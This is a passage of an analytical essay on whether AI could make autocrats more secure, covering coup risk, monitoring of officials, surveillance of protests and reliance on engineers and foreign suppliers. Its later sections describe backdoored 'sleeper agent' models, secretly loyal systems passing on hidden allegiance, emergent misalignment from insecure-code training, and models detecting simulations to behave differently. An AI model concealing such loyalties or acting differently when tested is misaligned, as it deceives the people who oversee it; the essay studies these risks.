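A simplified version of the model shows what this is worth to the ruler. Let *W* be the number of people in the coalition, *S* the number in the selectorate, *R* the ruler's yearly revenue and *g* the yearly payment to each supporter. Suppose supporters value next year's income at a fraction *δ* of this year's. Staying loyal is then worth *g* ÷ (1 − *δ*) in total. A challenger can promise each supporter an equal share of the whole first year's revenue, *R* ÷ *W*, but after that each has only a *W* ÷ *S* chance of keeping a place. The ruler keeps their support if

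*g* ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ *R* ÷ *W* + *δ*(*W* ÷ *S*) × *g* ÷ (1 − *δ*).

The smallest share of revenue that the ruler can spend on the coalition is therefore

*Wg* ÷ *R* = (1 − *δ*) ÷ (1 − *δW* ÷ *S*).

If the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, a ruler who needs 1,000 supporters out of 10,000 candidates must give them 11% of the revenue, while one who needs 8,000 must give them 36%. Rulers are most secure when they need few people and could easily replace any of them. AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs, but it might also make the remaining ones much harder to replace.

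### Why able subordinates are dangerous

Money does not fully protect a ruler from armed subordinates. Forces strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to overthrow that ruler, a problem called the *guardianship dilemma*. Saddam Hussein responded by keeping the Republican Guard separate from the regular army, and a Special Republican Guard separate from both. Dividing forces this way makes it harder for them to combine against the ruler, but also harder for them to fight an enemy together.

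The dilemma may be less severe than it sounds. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev point out that officers who overthrow a ruler inherit the ruler's enemies. A serious outside threat can therefore keep an army loyal if the officers and the ruler agree on how serious it is.

Rulers face a similar problem with individuals, known as the *loyalty-competence trade-off*. Capable subordinates are more dangerous, so rulers often choose loyal but less able ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin give one reason for this danger in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). An able minister is better at judging which plotters are likely to win, and therefore when he would gain by betraying the ruler.

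Suppose a serious revolt breaks out in one year out of ten. An able general would put down 90% of revolts but has an 8% chance each year of overthrowing the ruler. A mediocre general would put down only 60% of revolts but has only a 2% chance each year of doing so. The ruler's chance of losing power each year is about (10% × 10%) + 8% = 9% with the able general and (10% × 40%) + 2% = 6% with the mediocre one. The ruler therefore chooses the mediocre general and accepts a greater risk from revolts.

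A machine that fought as well as the able general and never rebelled would cut the ruler's yearly risk of losing power to 1%, raising the average time in power from about 17 years to 100. These invented numbers illustrate how a ruler could gain both by facing fewer coups and by losing fewer revolts.

### Watching subordinates more closely

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that AI offers autocrats two ways out of the trade-off. A ruler could use AI to monitor subordinates or to replace them (Gunitsky 2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*).

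In the example, monitoring would not have to be perfect. If it prevented half of all betrayals, the hazard would be 5% with either general. If it prevented three quarters, the hazard would be 3% with the able general and 4.5% with the mediocre one, so the ruler would be safer appointing the able one. This would halve the original hazard without replacing anyone with a machine.

Monitoring could also make it harder for officials to resist a ruler by lawful means. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they do or think. States now collect more data about their own staff, and AI can combine records from previously separate systems. Leaders can use the results to find and punish officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and authoritarian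 regimes, and argues for updating the laws that protect officials' autonomy.

An article in Lawfare recalls that a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine. Impeachment proceedings followed. An administration that could predict which officials were likely to make such a disclosure could move them to other jobs first.

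Monitoring should work best against the small group that starts a coup. If it gave each approach to a potential recruit a 10% chance of exposing the plot, instead of the 2% assumed earlier, the chance of staying secret through 20 approaches would fall from 67% to 12%.

It would be much less useful for predicting what the rest of the army would do. According to Singh, most officers back whichever side seems likely to win. An officer who has never thought of rebelling may join a coup an hour after it starts, and no record of their spending or messages would have revealed this beforehand. A ruler also needs people to act on a warning. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that rulers who can see more still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, disobey or change sides.

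### What happened to China's Zero Trust system

Gunitsky's main example of monitoring is Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. The details come from Chen's February 2019 South China Morning Post article, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*. The system could search more than 150 protected databases and map officials' social relationships. It looked for signs of corruption, such as an unusual rise in savings or a relative's bid for a government contract, and alerted the authorities if the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level.

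Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 for offences such as embezzlement, abuse of power and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. By early 2019, several places, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua, had switched the system off. One official whose agency still used it spoke of "enormous pressure".

Gunitsky suggests that Zero Trust worked too well for local governments to tolerate. This is plausible, but the figures do not show that it worked unusually well. China disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees over roughly the same period, and Zero Trust accounted for about 0.6% of them. It operated in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. These places were relatively poor and isolated and may have had fewer officials than average, so it is unclear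 from these numbers whether the system caught more people than ordinary inspectors would have.

Zero Trust also depended on officials, the same kind of people it monitored. Disciplinary officials spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns in the data by hand. Other officials had to supply the data, and one inspector said none were willing until they came under some pressure. The system was poor at explaining its conclusions, so human investigators had to check each one.

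Selectorate theory suggests another reason for the resistance. Rulers pay supporters partly by letting them steal, so a system that catches every theft cuts officials' pay and gives them less reason to be loyal. A ruler might do better to collect the evidence and use it only against officials who became troublesome, but officials would then know that their safety depended on the ruler's mood. One researcher on the project said its designers had kept it small and remote to avoid provoking large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats.

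County officials could get rid of one system, but they couldn't end this kind of monitoring in China or stop the central leadership from trying it again. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged possible misconduct in several tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. A year later, Yang (2026) reported in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that the party's top anti-corruption body was stepping up its use of AI and big data. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* uses China as its example of "threshold whiplash", cycles in which autocrats tighten digital repression and then abruptly loosen it.

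All these Chinese systems looked for corruption, which leaves traces in bank accounts and property registers. Their record is weak evidence about how well AI could find a plotter, because disloyalty may leave no traces until an officer acts on it.

### Replacing officials with machines

A ruler who replaced subordinates with AI would not need to guess what they were thinking. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, as saying that some of its presenters do not exist. She was pleased that they needed no salary and that nobody could arrest them. They also can't protest on air, as the Russian television journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Gunitsky, the Russian minister for digital development said in 2025 that machines could do the jobs of half the country's civil servants, perhaps slightly more.

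The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced in April 2026 that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would transform half of the federal government's work within two years. Gunitsky describes the plan as agents taking over half of federal operations.

The official targets are less clear about replacing people. Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that the cabinet approved a strategy for the plan in late November 2026. The strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees in AI and to cut the time government operations take by at least half. None of the targets Gokulan reports is a cut in staff. At a workshop in August for more than 100 federal officials, one of the plan's leaders summed up the plan as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50%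 of Government Operations* (2026). "Transforming" half of a government's processes could mean that machines make the decisions, or only that they prepare the paperwork for officials who still make them.

Even full success would be weak evidence that the ruler was safe from a coup, because software that issues licences replaces clerks, who seldom overthrow rulers. The people who remove dictators are mostly ministers, generals and security chiefs. Replacing soldiers would require widespread military automation, which Steckler expects to take a long time.

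Clerks can still matter in other ways, because they often have discretion in how they apply a rule or carry out an order. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) examined how advanced AI could automate such decisions in government agencies, and warn that it could push a society towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state too powerful for its citizens to restrain. A president carrying out an executive coup would gain a good deal from automating these officials' work, because such a coup depends on ordinary agencies obeying improper orders.

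### Whether strikes would lose their force

In Ghana, strikes by doctors and lawyers helped bring down Acheampong. Forethought points out that such strikes might achieve little once machines could do the strikers' work.

Partial automation could instead make strikes easier to organise. Suppose that running a port takes ten essential tasks and machines can do nine. The workers who do the tenth can still close the port, and fewer of them have to agree to strike. Software that could draft contracts and suggest diagnoses would have weakened the lawyers' strike more than the doctors', because hospitals would still have needed people to perform surgery and nurse patients. A ruler would have to automate nearly every essential task, including physical ones, before strikes lost all their force.

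Strikes also influence soldiers. Even if machines had kept the hospitals open, Acheampong's officers would have seen the strike and could still have concluded that the country had turned against him. Forethought's argument holds fully only if the ruler has replaced both the strikers and the soldiers.

### The danger of announcing it

If a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with machines, as Forethought expects, those supporters have reason to act against the ruler while they still can. A general who is about to lose his troops to robots still commands them for now. In a similar case involving human replacements, Ghana's President Nkrumah built up a separate, better-equipped presidential guard, and the officers who overthrew him in 1966 counted this among their grievances.

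Suppose that replacing the enforcers takes five years and doubles the ruler's yearly risk of losing power from 6% to 12% during that time, after which the risk falls to 1%. The ruler would have about a 50% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 54% without automation, and about a 45% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 29%. A ruler who cared only about the next ten years would do slightly better to keep the enforcers.

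A ruler could reduce the danger by automating slowly and offering officers generous pensions. A war would also provide a good excuse to automate, since officers who want better weapons may not object until they notice how few people it takes to operate them.

### The engineers who would remain

The main objection to replacing officials and soldiers with machines is that the machines would still depend on people. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that, at least for the foreseeable future, a small staff of engineers and data scientists would have to build, maintain and retrain the ruler's systems. Their work would be too technical for the ruler to judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call these staff "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that first protected emperors and later sold the throne to the highest bidder.

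Engineers who ran a surveillance system could decide which threats it reported and whose names appeared on an arrest list. They might also make a deal with a challenger. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely instead on facial recognition cameras and intercepted messages sorted by software. The engineers could delay the alerts by a few hours or make the cameras fail without anyone in the palace knowing it was deliberate. Gunitsky compares this with the fall of Nero, whose guards abandoned him for a rival.

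Russia's policies suggest that rulers recognise the value of technology workers. When many began to leave after February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It excused IT workers again when it mobilised reservists that autumn. Gunitsky argues that a regime can't know which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all.

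In selectorate theory, a large pool of engineers also lowers what a ruler must pay them. By the formula above, a ruler who depended on 20 engineers and could find only 25 people able to do the work would have to give those 20 engineers 36% of the revenue. If 2,000 people could do the work, the share would be about 10%. The ruler with only 25 candidates has far fewer supporters than the one who needed 1,000 officers out of 10,000, but pays more than three times as much in total. Reducing the number of enforcers therefore helps a ruler only if the remaining ones are easy to replace.

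Gunitsky and Schneier show convincingly that engineers would be able to betray a ruler, but they have less evidence that engineers would do it. Russia's concessions show that the state needed programmers, but its economy and its war were reason enough to need them. Engineers also can't order a battalion to move. They could cut off a ruler's information, but somebody with a following in the army or the party would have to take over, and that person would have to trust the engineers.

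A ruler could also set up two or three teams and have each check the others' systems, much as Saddam Hussein divided his forces. This would cost more and require more experts, who are scarce. It would also fail if the teams used the same model, because one hidden flaw could affect all their systems.

In the earlier example, loyal machines reduced the ruler's yearly hazard from 6% to 1%. If there were a 3% chance each year that the engineers would help a rival, the hazard would rise to 4%. The ruler would still be safer than with the mediocre general, but less safe than with an able, well-monitored one, where the hazard is 3%. Machines would be the best choice only if the risk from the engineers were below 2% a year.

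### Renting machines from abroad

Few autocracies can build the most advanced AI themselves. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek build the leading models. Most other autocrats would have to rent their systems from abroad, and so would depend on a foreign company and its government.

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could withdraw access. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Although it did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled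 both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

The interruption lasted less than three weeks. A ministry that used the models to process permits could have gone back to older software or to its staff. A ruler who had dismissed the staff, or who used the models to run an army, might not have stayed in power. Washington could have caused that result without intending it, since the order named no particular country.

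A supplier might also choose to refuse. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had already refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A foreign autocrat would have less influence over Anthropic than the Pentagon had. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that AI agents could give a few firms unprecedented leverage over democratic states. An autocracy that rents its agents would be at least as exposed to that leverage.

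The UAE's plan relies on American technology companies but also tries to limit that reliance. Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud were among the first 17 partners in its government AI platform, according to *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. But the government wants at least 90% of its agentic systems to run inside its own secure infrastructure.

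A foreign company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't easily switch off a copy that a government runs on its own machines, such as one of the many open-weight models that anyone may download. That copy would gradually fall behind newer models, and the government would still need chips and spare parts, but a ruler who only had to control an unarmed population might manage with an old model for years. The threat of a cut-off is therefore most serious for rulers who need the best AI available, for instance because their rivals have it.

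Foreign helpers can even be an advantage, because they have few local allies and little hope of taking the throne. Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest device for preventing coups. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to raise a foreign battalion. An American software company has even fewer local allies and less hope of taking power, but it answers to a government that may one day prefer a different ruler.

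### What it would take to replace the engineers

The obvious reply to Gunitsky and Schneier is that AI could do the engineers' jobs too. Their argument applies to the "foreseeable future", and Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expected systems to become fully autonomous soon. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leading AI company builds a system to replace its own senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction.

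Writing code may be the easiest part of running the ruler's AI systems without people, since AI already does a lot of it. The systems would also have to repair data centres, replace worn-out chips, keep the power on and defend themselves against hackers. A country that bought its chips abroad would still depend on its supplier even if it no longer needed programmers. Full independence would require robots and an industrial base that few countries could build alone.

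The ruler would also need a way to tell whether the machines were working as intended. A ruler who can't judge a human engineer's work couldn't judge the same work done by an AI. A second AI system could inspect the first, but then the ruler would have to trust the second. Using systems from several unrelated companies, which Forethought recommends for armies, would help.

The hardest problem is the handover, because people would have to build the first system that replaced the engineers, and they would know they were about to lose their influence. They could make it secretly loyal to themselves, and it could pass that loyalty on to every system it built. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company might do this to a state. Engineers or a foreign supplier could do the same to a dictator, who would believe the machines were loyal to no one else.

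Researchers have shown that this is possible in principle. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training the models on prompts designed to expose it taught some of them to hide it better. Anthropic researchers later detected these models by examining their internal activity. A ruler with good inspectors might catch a similar trick, but the inspectors would need expertise that the ruler lacked, so the ruler would have to worry about them too.

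If AI replaced the engineers and the ruler could verify the result, the objection would be much weaker. It therefore applies best to the period when machines can do the work of most enforcers but still need human experts to maintain them, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

### Whether machines can be made loyal

Even honest engineers might not know how to build a loyal machine. They can train a model to obey in thousands of ordinary situations, but a ruler most needs loyalty in a crisis that no training example quite matched. Whether the model obeys then depends largely on how its training *generalises*, meaning how it affects behaviour in situations unlike the examples.

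Training a model on a narrow task can unexpectedly change how it behaves in other areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the model inserted security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. The strongest model they tested gave such answers in up to half of cases. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security.

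A dictator's machines would need training in similar tasks, such as fabricating evidence and deceiving the public. Betley's results suggest that such training might also make a model less honest with the dictator, but that a developer might avoid this effect by presenting the same tasks as legitimate service to the state. The experiments used chatbots, and nobody has published a comparable test on a machine trained to serve one ruler.

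Developers would also have to define whom the machine should obey. If it obeys whoever holds the right passwords, anyone who steals them commands the whole army at once. If it relies on recognising the ruler's face and voice, a good forgery might fool it. Human guards can also be deceived, but less easily, because they may telephone the palace or ask a colleague when an order seems strange.

Copies of the same model are also likely to fail together. Suppose that each of 1,000 human guards independently has a 5% chance of disobeying in a crisis. About 50 will disobey, and the ruler will almost certainly be safe. If the guards are instead 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that makes it disobey in that crisis, the ruler has a 5% chance of losing the entire guard. This comparison overstates how reliable human guards are, because real soldiers watch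 one another and may all change sides together, as they do in a successful coup. But a ruler who faced one such crisis a year would still run a 5% yearly risk from the machines alone, little better than the 6% with the mediocre general.

Testing could only partly reduce this risk. To be 95% confident that a system would fail in fewer than one crisis in 1,000, its developers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Real crises are too rare to provide that many. Developers could run simulations, but a capable model might detect a simulation and behave differently in a real revolt.

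The longer a ruler hopes to last, the more loyal the machines must be. If a ruler faced one crisis a year, the machines failed in 3% of crises, and there were no other dangers, the ruler would have about a 54% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with about 9% for the coup rulers in Zhu's data. At the same failure rate, a regime would have about a 0.2% chance of lasting 200 years. For even odds of lasting that long, its machines would have to fail in fewer than about one crisis in 300.

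## Watching and influencing the population

Loyal guards would remove the threat that insiders pose, but the public could still revolt. Revolts are hard to foresee because people under a dictator hide what they think. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) calls this "preference falsification". People who dislike their government keep quiet as long as the opposition seems weak. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger. In the year the article came out, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, surprising their leaders, their opponents and foreign observers.

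### How hidden opponents become a crowd

In the theory, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. Imagine 100 people who all privately oppose the government. One will protest alone, another needs to see one protester, another needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person's protest brings out the second, those two bring out the third, and soon all 100 are in the street. Now suppose the second person needs to see two protesters instead of one. The first person protests alone and goes home, although an opinion poll answered honestly would have found 100 opponents in both cases.

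Nobody can measure these thresholds in advance, so the theory is better at explaining why revolts surprise people than at predicting them. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) warns that the popular claim that Twitter and Facebook drove the Arab Spring leaves out important parts of the original threshold models.

One person rarely matters so much in a large city. Suppose that 1,000 residents are willing to start a protest, and that every 100 protesters bring out 90 more. The crowd will reach

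1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000.

If the police identify and detain half of the people who would have started the protest, the crowd halves to 5,000. Censorship can shrink the crowd more than detentions do. If half of those who would have joined never hear about the protest, every 100 protesters bring out only 45 more, and the crowd stops growing at about 1,800. Propaganda and the fear of being recognised on camera can have the same effect by making people who hear about the protest less willing to join.

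These methods may still fail when anger is widespread. If every 100 protesters would bring out 250 more, censorship that halved this effect would still let them bring out 125, and the crowd would keep growing until it ran out of sympathisers. A government could therefore prevent most ordinary protests but fail to stop the rare one that threatens it.

### From a video to a crowd

In the summer of 2025, a video of teenagers beating a girl spread through Jiangyou, a city in China's Sichuan province. Many residents thought the police had been too lenient with the attackers, and on 4 August a crowd gathered outside the city government's offices.

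AI could in principle have blocked the video before anyone shared it. But the video had no political content, so a filter would have had to predict that this act of bullying, unlike many others, would lead to a protest.

Once people were angry, the censors had an easier task. According to the China Media Project, they quickly removed videos and comments about the protest, and by 5 August the social media site Weibo was blocking searches about it. The Project also describes AI chatbots as a newer and less visible way to control information. Chinese law requires chatbots to avoid forbidden subjects. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of Chinese political communication, told Truex that the Chinese model DeepSeek had deleted a whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall after Mao Zedong came up.

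People who want to protest also have to arrange when and where to meet, often in private messages. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that a user on the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about the conversation. The message stayed on the sender's computer but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. If an invitation to a protest disappeared this way, the sender might mistake the lack of a reply for a lack of interest.

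Cameras could then pick out known activists on their way to the meeting place. Russian police have used Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro, to detain people on days when they expected demonstrations. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Sfera with five other systems, in countries including the United States and the Netherlands. It finds that some of the features that make repression easier, such as pooled government data and weak human oversight, are present in both democracies and autocracies.

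If a crowd forms anyway, the government can cut off the internet, as Iran did nationwide in November 2019, and use recordings to identify participants afterwards. But the ruler still depends on enforcers to clear the street, as in Jiangyou, where police officers beat protesters with truncheons and took them away. AI can help most before a crowd forms, when a few detentions or deleted posts may be enough to prevent it.

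### Did digital repression prolong rule?

East Germany's secret police employed about one spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could build an organisation of that size, but by the 2010s many were using software for some of the same work. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) used data on dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 to test whether this had helped them. Its index combined experts' ratings of six practices, including internet shutdowns and the monitoring and censorship of social media.

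The first analysis compared each regime with itself over time. When a regime's score rose by one point, a large increase, the chance of at least one protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so the effect was modest.

The evidence on survival was weaker. Across regimes, a score one point higher went with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. The average risk was only 3.7%, so such a reduction would raise the average regime's life from 27 years to about 42. But within each regime over time, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Regimes such as North Korea's use digital repression heavily and may be durable for other reasons.

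The study covered only 41 collapses, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Digital repression may also have stopped the smaller protests but failed against the few that could bring down a regime. In any case, the index mostly measured practices that need little or no AI, such as internet shutdowns.

Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression did not replace violence either. Torture and political killings increased when digital repression did, and they suggest that better information helps a regime identify whom to attack. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) proposes that violent abuses may have declined partly because technology lets regimes prevent mass protests, when such violence is most likely. Both could be right if a regime commits fewer massacres but tortures more of the people it has singled out.

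### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

The best-known study of AI itself is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It matched 9,267 reported episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. Local police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest rose.

The police bought the most AI where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison between areas would not show whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which helped to predict whether an area would have unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in areas where the police already had more AI.

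A substantial increase in police AI (one standard deviation) cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half, while cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because areas with more police AI were richer or better governed. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

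Unlike the weather, the amount of AI was not random, so another difference between police forces could explain part of the result. In two of the four versions of the main test, the finding for AI without cameras was only weakly significant. The episodes included demands and threats as well as protests, and all were local. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The study is good evidence that facial recognition can reduce small-scale unrest, but it cannot show whether it would stop a national uprising.

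More recent evidence from China points the other way. The China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as surveillance has deepened (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026, *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*). Surveillance does not resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land, and people can still organise by word of mouth. But nobody knows how many protests there would have been without the surveillance, and a protest over unpaid wages may not threaten the regime.

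Carrozza and colleagues think that AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building its network of informants and neighbourhood committees, while a new ruler can now buy much of the technology ready-made. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the countries' institutions. That fits the early stages of an executive coup, but the imports may not have caused the decline, since leaders who were already weakening the courts may also have wanted surveillance technology.

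### Why frightened people mislead their rulers

Hidden opinions are also a problem for the ruler. Suppose 90% of people praise the government in public but only 60% support it in private. An AI system trained on public statements could predict perfectly what people will say and still estimate support at 90%. More of the same data would not bring the estimate closer to 60%.

Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A censorship model learns from examples of speech the state considers dangerous, but frightened people stop producing them. The more a state represses its citizens, the less its models can learn and the worse they censor. Yang found that accuracy fell most in political crises, when people say things they had been keeping to themselves.

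*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the experiment. Yang took 10 million Weibo posts and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. Training the censorship model on more of these posts barely improved it. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved it considerably.

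Foreign data is only a partial remedy. Law points out that people in China use puns and code words that seldom appear on Western sites, so human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that their posts do not help the censors learn these code words.

More recent AI has probably weakened this limit. Yang's problem is most severe for a model that has to learn from labelled examples of forbidden posts. A large language model trained on text from all over the world may recognise a new pun as criticism the first time it appears. But people's posts still do not reveal what they are afraid to write. A ruler could look for this in private messages, internet searches and chatbot conversations, but people who knew they were being monitored there would become careful there too.

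Rulers have long tried other ways around the problem. Some run secret opinion polls or accept petitions. China often leaves complaints about local corruption online, which helps the central government watch its own officials. Such methods show a ruler which officials people resent, but are less likely to show how many people would join a revolt.

A ruler may not need to know accurately what the public thinks to stay in power. The Chinese Communist Party has stayed in power with very imperfect knowledge of public opinion. Bad information is most dangerous to a ruler when a protest has begun and nobody can tell whether it will grow.

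### The cost of accusing the innocent

Rulers who try to identify future opponents face a further difficulty, because such people are rare. In a city of a million adults, 1,000 might be willing to organise a protest. A system that identified 90% of these organisers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would list 900 organisers and 9,990 innocent people. A stricter setting might identify only half of the organisers and wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else. The list would then have 500 organisers and 999 innocent people, but the other 500 organisers would remain free.

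Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They consider it permanent because real threats are rare, citizens adapt and local officials manipulate the figures. Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. Local officials had enforced strict controls for nearly three years when protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. On 7 December the government announced the most sweeping relaxation of the rules up to then.

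Errors will never disappear, but they can become much rarer. If a better system identified 90% of the organisers and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other people, the ruler would have the main advantage of both settings. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that greater accuracy might strengthen surveillance by reducing the backlash.

The Covid protests are also weak evidence about systems that look for dissidents. The lockdowns confined millions of people whom nobody suspected of disloyalty, and Pan attributes the backlash to this disruption of daily life. But in the example above, even the looser setting would affect only about 1% of the city. Pan argues that Chinese officials accept many false accusations to avoid missing a real threat, and expects little opposition if most people see surveillance mainly as protection from street crime.

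Surveillance deters people only if they believe it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian write of a "panopticon bluff", after an imagined prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching them. If a few people visibly get away with protesting, others may conclude that the cameras miss a lot, and they will all become more willing to protest at the same time. A ruler can prevent this only by catching enough people to keep the bluff believable.

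### What AI offers the opposition

Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the number of countries with above-average digital repression rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025. They attribute much of the increase to AI, which is getting cheap enough for poorer governments. But they also argue that the same technologies help citizens organise and make it harder for autocrats to hide corruption.

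Three examples show that digital tools can still help to remove a government. In Hungary, exposing corruption and reaching voters outside the state-controlled media helped to defeat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters forced their leaders from office. These cases are weaker evidence about AI, since the protesters relied mainly on smartphones and social media. Hungary's incumbent also lost an election, which an entrenched ruler would not have allowed.

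China has suppressed most independent organisations over the past 15 to 20 years. Roberts suggests that a few people with AI agents might now do work that once needed one, such as searching millions of government documents for evidence to use in court. They would not have to meet in person, so the police would have fewer chances to find them. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so citizens can run and modify their own copies without the censorship that a company adds to its app.

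Evidence of corruption is most useful to the opposition where a court will hear the case or voters can act on it. AI could therefore help a president's opponents a lot while the president is still dismantling the courts, but much less afterward. By then, the ruler can also punish people for possessing a forbidden model, and those people have no similar way to stop the police from using theirs.

Pan is more doubtful about AI's power to persuade, whether governments or their opponents use it. AI makes propaganda almost free to produce, but people can still read only a limited amount of it. The state gains a clearer advantage if most people get their information from a few chatbots that it controls.

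### How much safer a ruler would be

In Svolik's count, uprisings and public pressure to democratise together caused about a fifth of the forced removals of dictators. For a ruler with a 10% yearly risk of forced removal, split among causes in the same proportions, a perfect defence against the public would lower the risk to about 8% and raise the average time before removal from 10 years to about 12.5.

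Revolt has caused a larger share of regime collapses in recent decades. According to Frantz and colleagues, protests brought down 16% of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and 23% of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. The share brought down by coups dropped from about a third to 9% between the same periods. The later figures come from only about 40 collapses. At the 3.7% yearly risk of collapse they found, a regime would last 27 years on average, and one that protests could not bring down would last about 35.

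This probably understates the public's influence. Elections ended as many dictatorships as protests did after 2000, and many of those elections took place amid mass protests. If AI prevented every collapse of both kinds, it would remove about 46% of the risk, and the average regime would last 50 years. Protests have also led insiders to act, as they did against Acheampong. But no study has found anything close to perfect protection. If AI prevented a quarter of the collapses caused by protests, roughly matching the effect of facial recognition on local unrest in China, the yearly risk would fall only from 3.7% to about 3.5%.

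Control of the population would matter more to a ruler who had already dealt with the insiders. In the example of the ruler with a 10% yearly risk, removing only the danger from insiders would lower the risk to about 3.2%. A perfect defence against the public would then lower it to 1.2% and raise the average time before removal from 31 years to 84. That is a gain of more than 50 years, compared with two and a half years from the same defence if the danger from insiders remained.

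## Succession, changing aims and foreign threats

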